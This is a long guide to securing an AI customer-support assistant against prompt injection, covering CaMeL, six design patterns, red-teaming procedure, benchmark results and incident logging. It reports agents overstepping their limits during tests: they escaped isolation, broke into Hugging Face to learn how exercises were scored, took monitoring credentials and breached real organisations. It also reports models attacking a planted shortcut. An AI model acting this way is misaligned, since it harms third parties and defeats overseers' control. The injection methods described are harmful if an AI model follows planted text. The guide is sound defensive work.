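The most thorough defence in the research literature separates the planning model from text that might corrupt it. Willison proposed the basic idea in 2023: one model can use tools, and another, which can't, reads untrusted text. CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, adds a record of where every value came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works.

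Suppose one of the retailer's employees types, "Forward the complaint about order 4471 to the company that makes the seal. Their address is in last month's tickets."

1. Planning. The first model receives this request and the descriptions of the tools, and nothing else. It writes a short program: fetch the complaint, fetch the tickets, extract the manufacturer's address, send the complaint to it. The model never sees the text of a ticket.
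2. Execution. Ordinary software runs the program line by line and stores each result under a name, such as *address*.
3. Reading. Where a line requires somebody to understand untrusted text, the software hands the text to the second model, which has no tools. This model returns a value of the kind the program asked for, in this case an email address.
4. Tracking. The software tags each value with its sources and with the people who may read it, and keeps track of which values depend on which others.
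5. Checking. Before each tool call, a policy in ordinary code looks at the tool, the values and their tags, and allows or refuses the call.

Suppose a ticket contains planted instructions to look up every order and mail the results to a stranger. The second model may try to follow them, but it can only return a value, and the program has no step that looks up every order. A cleverer attacker plants a false address for the manufacturer. The program then runs as planned and tries to send the complaint to the attacker. Separating the two models doesn't prevent this, which is why CaMeL needs the last two steps. The tag shows that the address came from a ticket, and a policy that allows only recipients from the retailer's own list of suppliers blocks the message.

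Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective of the ten defences they tested, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of five models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it in systems where one agent delegates work to others. They set no policies, so the fifth step had no effect on their results. The average attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. Nearly all of the drop came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the attacks rarely worked on the other three even without CaMeL.

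The 2026 tests measured usefulness on a different benchmark, made up of industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 for the two strongest models. Tallam and Miller cite an early result from other researchers, in which 67% of AgentDojo's tasks were completed under CaMeL, but the 2026 tests are a better guide to how much CaMeL reduces usefulness now.

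Most of the lost tasks failed because the first model had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that opens a file and finds it needs a second one can fetch it, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already provides for that case. CaMeL also makes more model calls, and in the tests for *ToolFence* (2026) it ran significantly slower than defences based on prompts or filters. Someone also has to write and maintain a policy for each tool, which is a lot of work for a company with hundreds of tools. These drawbacks may depend on the design. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) reports only a "modest loss in utility" for FIDES, a planner that tracks untrusted data in a similar way.

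This approach also has security gaps. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, every attack that still succeeded did so because one agent included outside text in its instructions to another, whose planner then treated the text as a trusted request. No attack succeeded against the researchers' modified version, which sends such text through a separate channel. The software that tracks values can also miss an indirect dependency, for example when untrusted text determines whether a line of code runs rather than what it contains. CaMeL's tagging also does not correct false statements in a ticket.

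The retailer has a more basic difficulty because CaMeL trusts the person who makes the request, which is reasonable for an employee but not for a customer. When a customer emails the assistant, the email is the request, so if the first model plans from it, an attacker who sends an email can write the plan. The retailer could treat the email as untrusted data instead, but then the remaining instruction is roughly "deal with whatever this says". Ma and colleagues found that open-ended requests like this are the most dangerous. With no defence and a fixed set of attacks, 87.5% of the attacks on such tasks succeeded on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 64% and 43% for the two kinds of request that named the action.

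So the retailer's developers have to do the planning themselves, in advance, for the things customers usually want.

### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone can secure a general-purpose agent with current models, so they ask what a more limited agent can do safely. Their rule is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. They give six patterns that follow the rule to different degrees.

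| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Cause a wrong choice from the list |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside text | Change what goes into a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | Give a wrong answer about its own document |
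| Dual LLM | One model has tools; another reads untrusted text and returns values that the first can pass on but not read | Supply a false value |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Supply a false value |
| Context-minimisation | The application deletes the user's message once the model has turned it into a query | Distort the query |

One of the paper's examples is a furniture retailer's support chatbot, for which it suggests combining the action-selector pattern with context-minimisation. The paper considers planted text in the chatbot's knowledge base a small risk because employees write the knowledge base. The machine-parts retailer can't assume the risk is small for its tickets and manuals, but the same two patterns still suit its refunds. Here is how the patterns would apply to the customer whose pump seal arrived cracked.

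1. Software establishes who the customer is, without using the model.
2. A model with no tools reads the email and fills in a form with three fields. The first is the type of request, from a list of six. The second is an order number, in digits only. The third is a reason, from a list such as "damaged", "wrong part" and "late".
3. Software rejects the form if any field contains something else. From this point on, nothing uses the email itself.
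4. Software looks up the order among this customer's own orders and applies the refund rules.
5. A model writes the reply. Its context holds the outcome ("refund of €38 approved, order 4471") and the retailer's instructions on tone, and no text from the customer.

An attacker who completely controls the model in step 2 can make it output "damaged" when the order was actually late, or name another of his own orders. He could have done both by lying in plain English. Injection is still possible, but it no longer gains him anything over an ordinary false claim, which shops have long experience with.

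The form makes the assistant less flexible. Its reply can't address details the form doesn't capture, such as the pump being for a hospital. An email that asks for both a refund and advice on fitting the new seal doesn't fit the form, so it goes to a person. If a third of emails were like that, the retailer would have to consider whether a web page with a menu would work as well.

### The support assistant, redesigned

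The refund procedure fits into a wider redesign with four limits, all of them in ordinary code.

**Per-customer credentials.** The customer signs in, or types a code that the retailer sends to the address on the account. Software then obtains a token that expires after an hour and gives access only to that customer's orders, tickets and notes. The model never handles the token. If the model's output contains a request for another customer's order, the database rejects it.

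**Refund limits.** The order must belong to the customer, nobody gets a second refund on the same order, and the amount can't exceed the price paid or €200. The money goes back to the card or account that paid. Staff approve anything above €50. When the day's refunds reach €3,000, including those that staff have approved, the tool stops until a manager has looked at them. (Honest refunds are assumed to come to about €2,000 a day.)

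**Fixed recipients.** The reply tool has no field for a recipient. Software fills in the address on the customer's account.

Replies go out as plain text. Software deletes every web address from the model's output, including bare addresses that an email program would turn into links. It adds links only from a short list of the retailer's own pages.

The largest possible loss is easier to calculate than the likely one, because it needs no guess about how clever the attacker is. It does need some assumptions:

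- The attacker controls everything the model outputs, but not the surrounding code, the passwords or the staff's computers.
- Nobody notices for two days.
- The assistant handles no more than its usual 1,500 conversations a day and makes at most one refund in each.
- The order database covers 100,000 customers.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| False refunds | 1,500 × €200 × 2 = €600,000 | €3,000 × 2 = €6,000 |
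| Customers whose details reach a stranger | All 100,000 | None, unless the stranger can already read a customer's mail |
| Customers who could receive a wrong pressure limit | Anyone who writes | Anyone who asks about a manual that somebody has altered, or gets the wrong passage |

Without the third assumption, the old design would have no maximum, because it doesn't limit how many emails the assistant answers or how many refunds it makes in one conversation. It also doesn't prevent the assistant from making about 33 lookups per conversation, which would be enough to read all 100,000 records in two days.

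The €6,000 estimate holds even if staff approve every refund out of habit, as long as the manager doesn't also lift the daily limit out of habit. The estimate is high, because legitimate refunds would use up part of each day's €3,000. On the weekend of the 60 refunds, the new design would have stopped payments on Saturday.

The daily refund limit creates a new weakness. A few dishonest customers can use it up early in the day, and everyone else then has to wait for a manager. The retailer is still better off with the limit, because false refunds cost it money and late ones only cause some annoyance. A hospital or an airline might set the limit differently.

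With a per-customer token, the assistant also can't use other customers' tickets to find out that the seal on a certain pump tends to crack in frost. To make that information available, staff would have to turn useful tickets into articles, with the names removed, and somebody would have to read each article before it enters the index.

These restrictions do little about the wrong pressure limit. For that, the retailer can adapt another example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a chatbot that answers questions about medicines by showing the relevant parts of the official leaflet. The model would choose a passage from the manual, and software would copy it into the reply unchanged, with the manual's title and date. Text planted elsewhere in the index could then no longer alter a number, but it could still lead the model to choose the wrong passage. If somebody had altered the manual itself,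 the software would copy the dangerous figure. For pumps where a mistake could injure someone, the retailer is better off keeping the limits in a short table that an engineer has checked against the manufacturer's documents, and having software take the number from there.

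## How to red-team an application that contains AI

Red-teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. The retailer's redesigned assistant relies on ordinary code for protections such as the daily refund limit and the token that gives access to only one customer's records. This code may contain mistakes, so the retailer shouldn't trust its figure of €6,000 for the largest possible loss until somebody has tried to steal more.

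Companies use the term "red-teaming" for very different amounts of work. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed recent cases and research and found it unclear what red-teaming was supposed to include. They thought it could be valuable but said that presenting it as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater".

### Testing a model and testing an application

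Microsoft's AI red team, formed in 2018, had examined more than 100 products in over 80 operations by October 2024. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025) draws eight lessons from that work. It distinguishes models, which usually sit behind a cloud interface, from systems, which build a model into an application such as an assistant. Testing a model involves sending it text or images and judging its output. Testers of a system also have to account for filters, retrieval, tools and databases, any of which can stop an attack or make one possible.

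In one operation, testers found that a video-processing application used an outdated version of a common video library, and a malicious file could make the application contact internal services that outsiders should not reach. The owners updated the library and isolated it from the network. Testers who only sent prompts to the model would never have found this flaw. Testing only the model can also raise false alarms. If the retailer's model follows instructions in an email and requests a stranger's order, the test records a failure even though the database would refuse the lookup.

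The same model can also do well in one application and badly in another. VentureBeat compared results from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes how the company tested the model. In a restricted coding environment, injection failed in all 200 attempts. Where the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. The retailer can use such figures to choose a model, but it still has to test its own assistant.

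### The procedure, applied to the redesigned assistant

1. Choose a harm and work backwards from it. Bullwinkel and colleagues find this more useful than starting from a list of attacks. The retailer's three harms are a leaked address, a false refund and a wrong pressure limit.
2. Decide who the attacker is, and what that person can reach and knows. A stranger can send email. A customer also has real orders and past tickets, and a supplier can get a file into the index.
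3. Use the flow table to pick the paths that connect this attacker to that harm. For a supplier and a wrong pressure limit, the path runs from a manual through the index to the reply.
4. Build a copy of the whole application, with the real code, filters and permissions, and fill it with invented customers.
5. Plant harmless marker data in the places an attacker would want to reach.
6. Run each attack several times, since the model may respond differently to the same text.
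7. Score what the application did, and ignore how the reply sounds.
8. Fix the weakness, preferably outside the model. Then rerun the attack, some new variants of it and a set of honest requests.
9. Repeat the test whenever the model, system prompt, tools or index sources change.

Some testers in step 2 can play ordinary users who run into a failure by accident, as Microsoft's team also does. One of the retailer's testers should play a confused customer with an old pump. Giving the testers the system prompt and the list of tools takes little effort and reduces the time they waste guessing. It is also realistic, since a thief might get both from a former employee.

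A marker in step 5 is an invented piece of data that occurs nowhere else, such as a made-up street name in a fictional customer's address. If that name turns up in an email to somebody else or in a request to an outside server, testers can be sure the data has leaked. A model can translate or abbreviate a marker, so a search for the exact name could miss it. The database should therefore also log every time the assistant reads that customer's record.

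For the score in step 7, software should compare the application's state before and after each attack, checking, for example, whether the test ledger contains a new refund or whether the mail server accepted a message, and for whom. A language model could judge the transcripts instead, but Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, decided against this because an injection good enough to hijack the agent might hijack the judge too. State checks also stop testers from counting actions that the assistant only claims to have taken. If it writes that it has refunded €150 but never calls the refund tool, no money has moved, and the testers should record the false statement separately.

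The testers should also confirm that the attacker's goal is possible in the copy. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo checks this by giving the agent the malicious task as an ordinary user request, to see whether the agent can do it at all. If the refund tool isn't connected to the test ledger, every refund attack will fail and the assistant will look secure even if it is not.

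Fixes can introduce new faults, so Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend several rounds of attack and repair. In the second round, the retailer's testers should try to block legitimate refunds by using up the new daily limit.

### Four ways to find attacks

| Method | What it is good for | Where it falls short | Use at the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual testing | Attacks that combine several parts of the application; judging whether a result matters | Slow; depends on the testers' skill | A week before launch and after big changes |
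| Automated search | Many variants and many repeats | Can reword one trick thousands of times | Overnight runs against the copy |
| Fixed benchmark | Comparing models or versions on the same cases | Goes out of date; none of the cases involve pumps | Choosing a model; a quick check after an update |
| Public competition | Attacks that the company's own people wouldn't think of | Expensive; uneven effort across targets | Reading other people's results |

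AgentDojo is the best-known fixed benchmark for injection, although its designers meant others to keep adding attacks. It has four simulated settings (an office suite, the messaging service Slack, travel booking and banking). Debenedetti and colleagues wrote 97 user tasks and 27 attacker's goals, and paired every task with every goal in the same setting:

40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 test cases

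AgentDojo measures how many tasks an agent completes with no attack, how many it completes correctly under attack, and how often the attacker's goal succeeds. The 2024 models solved fewer than 66% of the tasks without an attack. Attacks succeeded in under 25% of cases against the best agents, and in 8% when an attack detector was added. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's instructions.

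The middle measure catches defences that block attacks but also keep the agent from doing its work. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports a test in which a filter called PromptGuard blocked most of the attacks, but the agent behind it finished the user's task only 16% of the time. The filter threw out any email or document it flagged, including the data the agent needed. A retailer that measured only the attack success rate would have missed this problem.

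A low attack success rate on a fixed benchmark may mean only that the attacks are old. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested this on an agent running the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models on AgentDojo. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes how it and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks on some of AgentDojo's office tasks and tried them on others they had set aside. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the application.

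CAISI's staff also added more serious goals, such as running an attacker's program and sending out all of a user's cloud files. The average success rate across five goals of very different severity was 57%, but the individual rates varied a lot. An average like this gives sending a harmless email the same weight as stealing a company's files, so the retailer should report each of its three harms separately.

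Automated search can generate far more attacks than a small team can, but finding more attacks does not always lead to a better defence. In an experiment described by Help Net Security, researchers at the University of Waterloo and two other universities ran two published attack tools against the same small model on 560 practice tasks. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer found 4,282. The researchers then retrained the model on each collection and attacked both versions with methods that neither had seen. At its worst, the version trained on the larger collection failed to resist 19 of 40 attacks, while the other version failed to resist 11. Forty tasks is a small sample, and the researchers had chosen tasks already known to be vulnerable, but the same pattern appeared in three of their four set-ups.

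They attribute this to each tool reusing a trick once it finds one that works. Both tools had checks to force variety, but the checks compared wording, so RL-Hammer could pass its check by changing capital letters. A supplier that reports "5,000 successful attacks" to the retailer may therefore have found only three weaknesses. The retailer would learn more from the number of distinct techniques and the number of flows on which each one worked.

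Simple manual attacks are also worth trying. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic methods often work as well as methods that need heavy computation and full access to the model, and that real attackers mostly use the basic ones. Their team uses automated tools to test more widely and estimate how often a failure occurs, but people still decide which harms to look for and how to combine weaknesses in different parts of a system.

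### What two public competitions found

In March and April 2025, the security firm Gray Swan ran a competition with the UK AI Security Institute. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios, for prizes worth $171,800. They succeeded more than 62,000 times, and every model failed in every scenario at least once. Indirect injection worked in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. When the goal was a forbidden action, such as an unauthorised purchase, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. If the retailer has only a few days for testing, it should spend most of that time on manuals, tickets and other text that the assistant fetches.

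A later competition covered only indirect injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Capability was only weakly related to resistance, so the 2024 finding that more capable models were easier to attack no longer held.

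In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took a harmful action and its reply showed no sign of it, so the published success rates are lower than a deployer might expect. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but hid the attack well enough to count in only about half of those. Opus 4.5 and other resistant models took the harmful action in 1% to 3% of attempts, whether or not they hid it. A false refund costs the retailer the same whether or not the reply mentions it, so the relevant rates for refunds are the higher ones, which count every harmful action.

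The attackers' work was also easier because they could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often attacks succeed in the real world.

Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time when tried on the other models, while none of those that had worked on the open model Qwen3 VL succeeded on Opus 4.5. A deployer that develops its attacks against a cheap model to save money may therefore learn very little about the expensive one it uses.

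Skill was also unevenly distributed among participants. The most widely useful family of attacks worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models, and all 63 examples came from one participant. If the retailer's own developers attack the assistant for a week and find nothing, they may not have anyone that skilled on the team. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* gives this as a reason to hold competitions, because dedicated people find new attacks on models that resist all known ones.

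### How much a clean test proves

Suppose the retailer's testers make 100 attempts at a false refund and all of them fail. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3%

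The limit after *n* clean attempts is about 3/*n*, so the testers would need about 3,000 clean attempts to bring it down to 0.1%. If the true rate were 3%, a thief who sent the retailer 20 emails would have about a 45% chance of getting at least one refund.

Even a much lower rate gives little comfort if the attacker can keep trying. At 1% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is

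1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

Both calculations assume that attempts are independent, which describes real attacks poorly, partly because some targets are weaker than others. Suppose an attack never works on nine of the assistant's flows but works 10% of the time on the tenth, for an average success rate of 1%. An attacker who spreads 200 attempts evenly across the flows has about an 88% chance of at least one success, close to the figure above. An attacker who finds the weak flow and sends all 200 attempts there is practically certain to succeed, while one who sends them all to a different flow will fail.

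Published results show the effect of these differences. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan benchmark in which attacks worked 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been 38% and 99%. When CAISI's staff repeated their five attacks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. It would have been nearly 100% if the attempts had been independent, so in some scenarios every repeat evidently failed.

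The other reason, which matters more for security, is that attackers learn from their failures, so *p* rises as the attack continues. In the 2026 competition, successes against several models began to rise more steeply somewhere between the 4,000th and 9,000th attempts, perhaps because participants had found a method that worked and were reusing it. The 3% limit applies only to further attacks of the same kind as the first 100. A new kind of attack may succeed far more often, as CAISI's jump from 11% to 81% illustrates, and no formula can calculate a limit for new attacks from the failure of old ones.

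Testers can let the attacker adapt, spread attempts over many scenarios, and report in how many scenarios the attacker succeeded within a stated number of attempts. In the competition, 0.5% of attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded, but those successes came in 13 of the 37 scenarios, or 35%.

### Injection rates in 2026

The newest models resist prompt injection much better than those of 2024, but the published rates measure different things. They can therefore vary widely even for one model, as they do for Opus 4.5.

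| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Public competition (Dziemian and colleagues) | Attempts that succeeded and stayed hidden | 0.5% |
| Browser, with new safeguards (Anthropic) | Attacks that succeeded | 1.4% |
| Gray Swan benchmark (The Decoder) | Successes at the first attempt | 4.7% |
| Browser, model alone (Anthropic) | Attacks that succeeded | 8.0% |
| Public competition (Dziemian and colleagues) | Scenarios in which any attempt succeeded | 35% |
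| Gray Swan benchmark (The Decoder) | Successes within 100 attempts | 63% |

The browser figures come from Anthropic, which gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment. The safeguards account for the whole difference between 8.0% and 1.4%, so 8.0% is the relevant figure for a deployer who rents the model without them.

Results for later models vary in the same ways.

| Model | Test | What the rate counts | Rate |
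|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own | Average over indirect attacks | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's, in OpenAI's card | Success within 15 attempts | 27.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's own, in a browser | Successes in 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's | Success within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own | Average over indirect attacks | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's, in OpenAI's card | Success within 15 attempts | 8.5% |
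| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's public tracker | Success within 15 attempts | 2.3% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan's public tracker | Success within 15 attempts | 94.3% |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports Astra's results and Sol's 27.0%. OpenAI's tests use attacks from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that the company also uses in training, which may help explain why Astra fails so rarely against them. OpenAI has dropped two older injection tests because recent models pass them almost every time. Sol's 3.77% appears in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, which notes that such percentages are not the probability of a breach in use.

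Adjusting for the number of attempts does not convert OpenAI's own rates into Gray Swan's, because the attacks differ too much. With 15 independent attempts, OpenAI's 0.21% for Astra would become about 3%, well below the 8.5% Gray Swan measured. Its 3.77% for Sol would become about 44%, well above the measured 27.0%. Gray Swan's set for Astra had 1,810 attacks that its staff selected from competitions held earlier in 2026.

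The results for Opus 5 come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. "Solved" is a strong word for zero successes in 129 scenarios. If the scenarios were a random sample of browser tasks, the 3/*n* rule would still allow attacks to succeed in up to about 2.3% of similar ones, and Gray Swan's attacks sometimes worked on the same model. Opus 5 is still a real improvement over the previous version, Opus 4.8, which scored 5.5% on Gray Swan's test, and Anthropic lists injection among the areas where Opus 5 gained most.

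The tracker's results are the newest, and they are the most independent because Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations and controls what it publishes, as iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports. Gray Swan developed some of the tracker's benchmarks with Nvidia, but Nvidia's own Nemotron did worst on injection. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 64.7%. The scores of 2.3% for Argon and 2.0% for Opus 5 don't justify a ranking, since Gray Swan renews its attacks and the two figures come from different publications. But a gap as wide as 2.3% to 94.3% within one tracker matters to a retailer that wants to run an open model on its own machines.

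### Keeping the test inside its limits

An agent may do things nobody planned during a red-team test. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, while working on hacking exercises. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages although the set-up was supposed to isolate them. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought the attack's main purpose was to find out how the exercises were scored.

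The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI, which was running the test, worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report on the incident.

Anthropic had similar trouble. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three Anthropic models got into real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. One model published a harmful package that ran on 15 systems.

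These tests measured the hacking skill of models with powerful tools, and the retailer's assistant is unlikely to do anything comparable. But the causes were ordinary. People assumed, without checking, that a test environment was closed, and nobody was watching its outgoing connections closely enough to stop the test in time.

OpenAI has since tightened isolation and now monitors every use of tools by Astra models, alerting people who can stop the work. It also tested whether models would again attack infrastructure outside their assigned task. The testers gave each model extremely hard exercises and planted a tempting shortcut in the surrounding system. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, made a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI warns that Astra's result is limited evidence of how it would behave in other situations. A tester should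 therefore not rely on a model to stay within its assigned task, especially when the task may be impossible.

Before the first attack, the retailer's testers should go through these points.

- The copy has its own passwords, and none of them works on a live system. The testers confirm this by trying them.
- The network blocks every outgoing connection except the one to the model provider. Mail, payments and web requests go to recorders that the testers control. Somebody tries to get out from inside the copy before the agent runs.
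- A written list states what the testers may attack. The courier's website and the suppliers' servers are not on it unless their owners have agreed, so the copy uses stand-ins for them.
- An automated attack tool is an agent too, and has the same restrictions as the assistant.
- The run has a spending limit and an end time. A named person watches the outgoing connections and can stop everything without asking anyone.

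At the retailer, the most likely accident is that a developer copies the test tickets into the live index after the test, which would poison it. When the testers finish, they should delete the test copy's index and saved notes, then search the live system for their markers.

Testing whether staff notice an attack and respond well is a separate exercise with its own planning.

### A report that somebody can act on

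Microsoft's red team describes each finding under five headings: the system, the actor, the steps of the attack, the weakness that made it possible, and the impact. These headings also suit a small company. Separating weakness from impact matters because different people deal with them. Microsoft's red team only finds risks and leaves the fixes to the product teams, which have the staff to make them.

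A deployer needs a few more entries. Here is an invented finding for the retailer.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| System | Support assistant, test copy of 3 December, with the versions of the model, system prompt and index |
| Actor and access | A supplier who can send manuals; knows nothing about the prompt |
| Steps | The supplier adds a misleading page to a manual; a customer later asks for a pressure limit; the assistant shows the wrong passage |
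| Evidence | 7 successes in 60 attempts, over 12 questions; all 7 on two questions about similar pumps; one technique |
| Weakness | Nobody reviews supplier files, and the model alone chooses the passage |
| Impact | A customer could run a pump at twice its safe pressure |
| Proposed fix | Software takes limits for these pumps from a table that an engineer has checked |
| Cost of the fix | Two days of an engineer's time; no effect on other answers |
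| Owner and date | Head of technical support, 15 December |
| Retest | The same 60 attempts, 60 new ones by a different tester, and 50 honest questions |

The evidence entry gives the raw counts because "12%" alone would hide the most useful fact, that the attack worked only where two pumps have similar names. The versions matter because the provider may update the model next month. Without them, if the attack failed on a retest, nobody could tell whether the fix or the update had stopped it.

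The report should also list what the testers did not try. If they never tried the path through old tickets, a reader who sees no finding about tickets may assume that path is safe. The working text of each attack should go in a separate file that few people can read. Dziemian and colleagues similarly published their test environment but shared most of the successful attacks only with the models' developers and two government institutes.

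There is no agreed standard for any of this yet. Gekker and colleagues consulted experts, who ranked specifications for top-tier red-teaming as the second most cost-effective thing the field could work on. Several of the paper's authors disclose that they work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and would gain from such a standard. Until one exists, a retailer that hires outside testers should put the entries above into the contract. Otherwise it may pay for a long list of successful prompts and still not know whether anyone could have taken more than €6,000.

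## How to detect, contain and recover from an incident

Testing finds some weaknesses before attackers do, but the retailer also needs a way to handle the ones it missed. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, rewrote NIST's general guide to this work, known as SP 800-61 revision 3. The 2012 edition had drawn incident response as a circle of four phases, from preparation to a review afterwards. Incidents were fairly rare then, and most organisations recovered within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so Nelson and colleagues replaced the circle with six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, which never stops. Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. (Japan's AI Safety Institute still attributes the four phases to the new edition, which may confuse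 anyone who reads both.)

Nelson and colleagues left out technical instructions because these change too quickly and vary too much between organisations. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) adds some of that detail for language models. It comes from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an open project under the standards body OASIS.

### Logs, and how long to keep them

Logging comes first because conversations can't be recorded after they happen. CoSAI lists 12 attributes that an application should record. The table groups the most useful ones by the question they help answer. It also includes staff approvals and changes to saved notes, which aren't on CoSAI's list.

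| Question | What the log needs |
|---|---|
| Whose email led to this refund? | The time, the signed-in customer, and one conversation number that links the email, the model's output and the payment |
| What did the model read? | The customer's message, the saved notes, the version of the system prompt, and the name and version of each retrieved passage |
| What did the model produce? | Its raw output, before any software changed it |
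| What did the application do? | Each tool call with its values and result, every refusal, and the employee who approved a payment |
| What will the model read next time? | Every change to a saved note, and the conversation that caused it |
| What had changed since last week? | The versions of the model, its settings, the index and the tools |
| Is somebody probing the assistant or running up the bill? | Tokens used and response times |

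The retailer has two reasons to store the model's raw output as well as the email it sends. The first, which CoSAI gives, is that a model may answer differently when it gets the same text twice, so the retailer can't find out what happened on Saturday by running Saturday's incoming email again on Monday. The second is specific to the retailer, whose software deletes web addresses from every reply. If the model tried to put an order history into a link to an attacker's server, the sent email would look harmless and only the raw output would contain the link.

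The logs should go straight to a separate server, where the assistant's accounts can add entries but not change them. The thieves in the Salesloft Drift case deleted the records of their searches, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July also obtained credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool.

Keeping full logs creates a privacy risk, since 90 days of them would put 135,000 conversations in one place. CoSAI briefly recommends privacy controls for stored prompts and says developers should decide at the design stage how long to keep data. The retailer could keep the full text for 90 days, with card numbers and passwords masked and access limited to two named people. It could keep the conversation numbers, versions and tool calls for a year. The log needn't include the text of each retrieved passage, because a version number is enough to find the passage in a dated copy of the index.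 When an incident opens, automatic deletion stops for the conversations involved. A lawyer should check these periods, since data-protection law may require shorter ones.

Deleting text destroys some evidence. If someone plants a record and triggers it four months later, the email that planted it will be gone, but the retailer would still know which customer's conversation created the record, and when.

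### From a report to a decision

The first report may come from a monitoring tool, a customer or another company. Nelson and colleagues want outsiders to have a way to report incidents, and want staff to take those reports seriously even when a stranger claims that one of the organisation's own systems is attacking them. Someone then checks that the event happened and estimates its severity and urgency.

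The retailer can start responding before it knows whether there is an attacker. Nelson and colleagues count violations of law or of the organisation's security policies as incidents, so sending an address to the wrong person is an incident even if a fault caused it. The cause still affects the next steps, because an attacker who is blocked from one route will probably look for another.

With good logs, staff can usually tell the causes apart. In the case of the burst pump, the log shows which passage of which manual the model chose. If the passage was about a different pump, the model chose badly, perhaps because planted text in the context led it there. If the passage was the right one, staff compare the number in it with the manufacturer's editions of the manual. If the number matches an old edition, the index is out of date. If it appears in no edition, somebody changed the file, by accident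 or on purpose, and staff need to find out who supplied it.

Staff should handle reports in order of priority rather than arrival. Nelson and colleagues suggest setting priorities by factors such as the importance of the affected system, the effect on data, how far an attacker has got and how easily the organisation can recover. A possibly wrong pressure limit therefore comes before any number of doubtful refunds, because it could cause an injury that nobody can reverse.

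Automatic detectors produce more reports than anyone can read. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, and the retailer's filter flags 90% of attacks (its sensitivity) and 1% of honest conversations (its false-alarm rate). The chance that a flagged conversation is really an attack is

(0.9 × 0.0001) / (0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.9%

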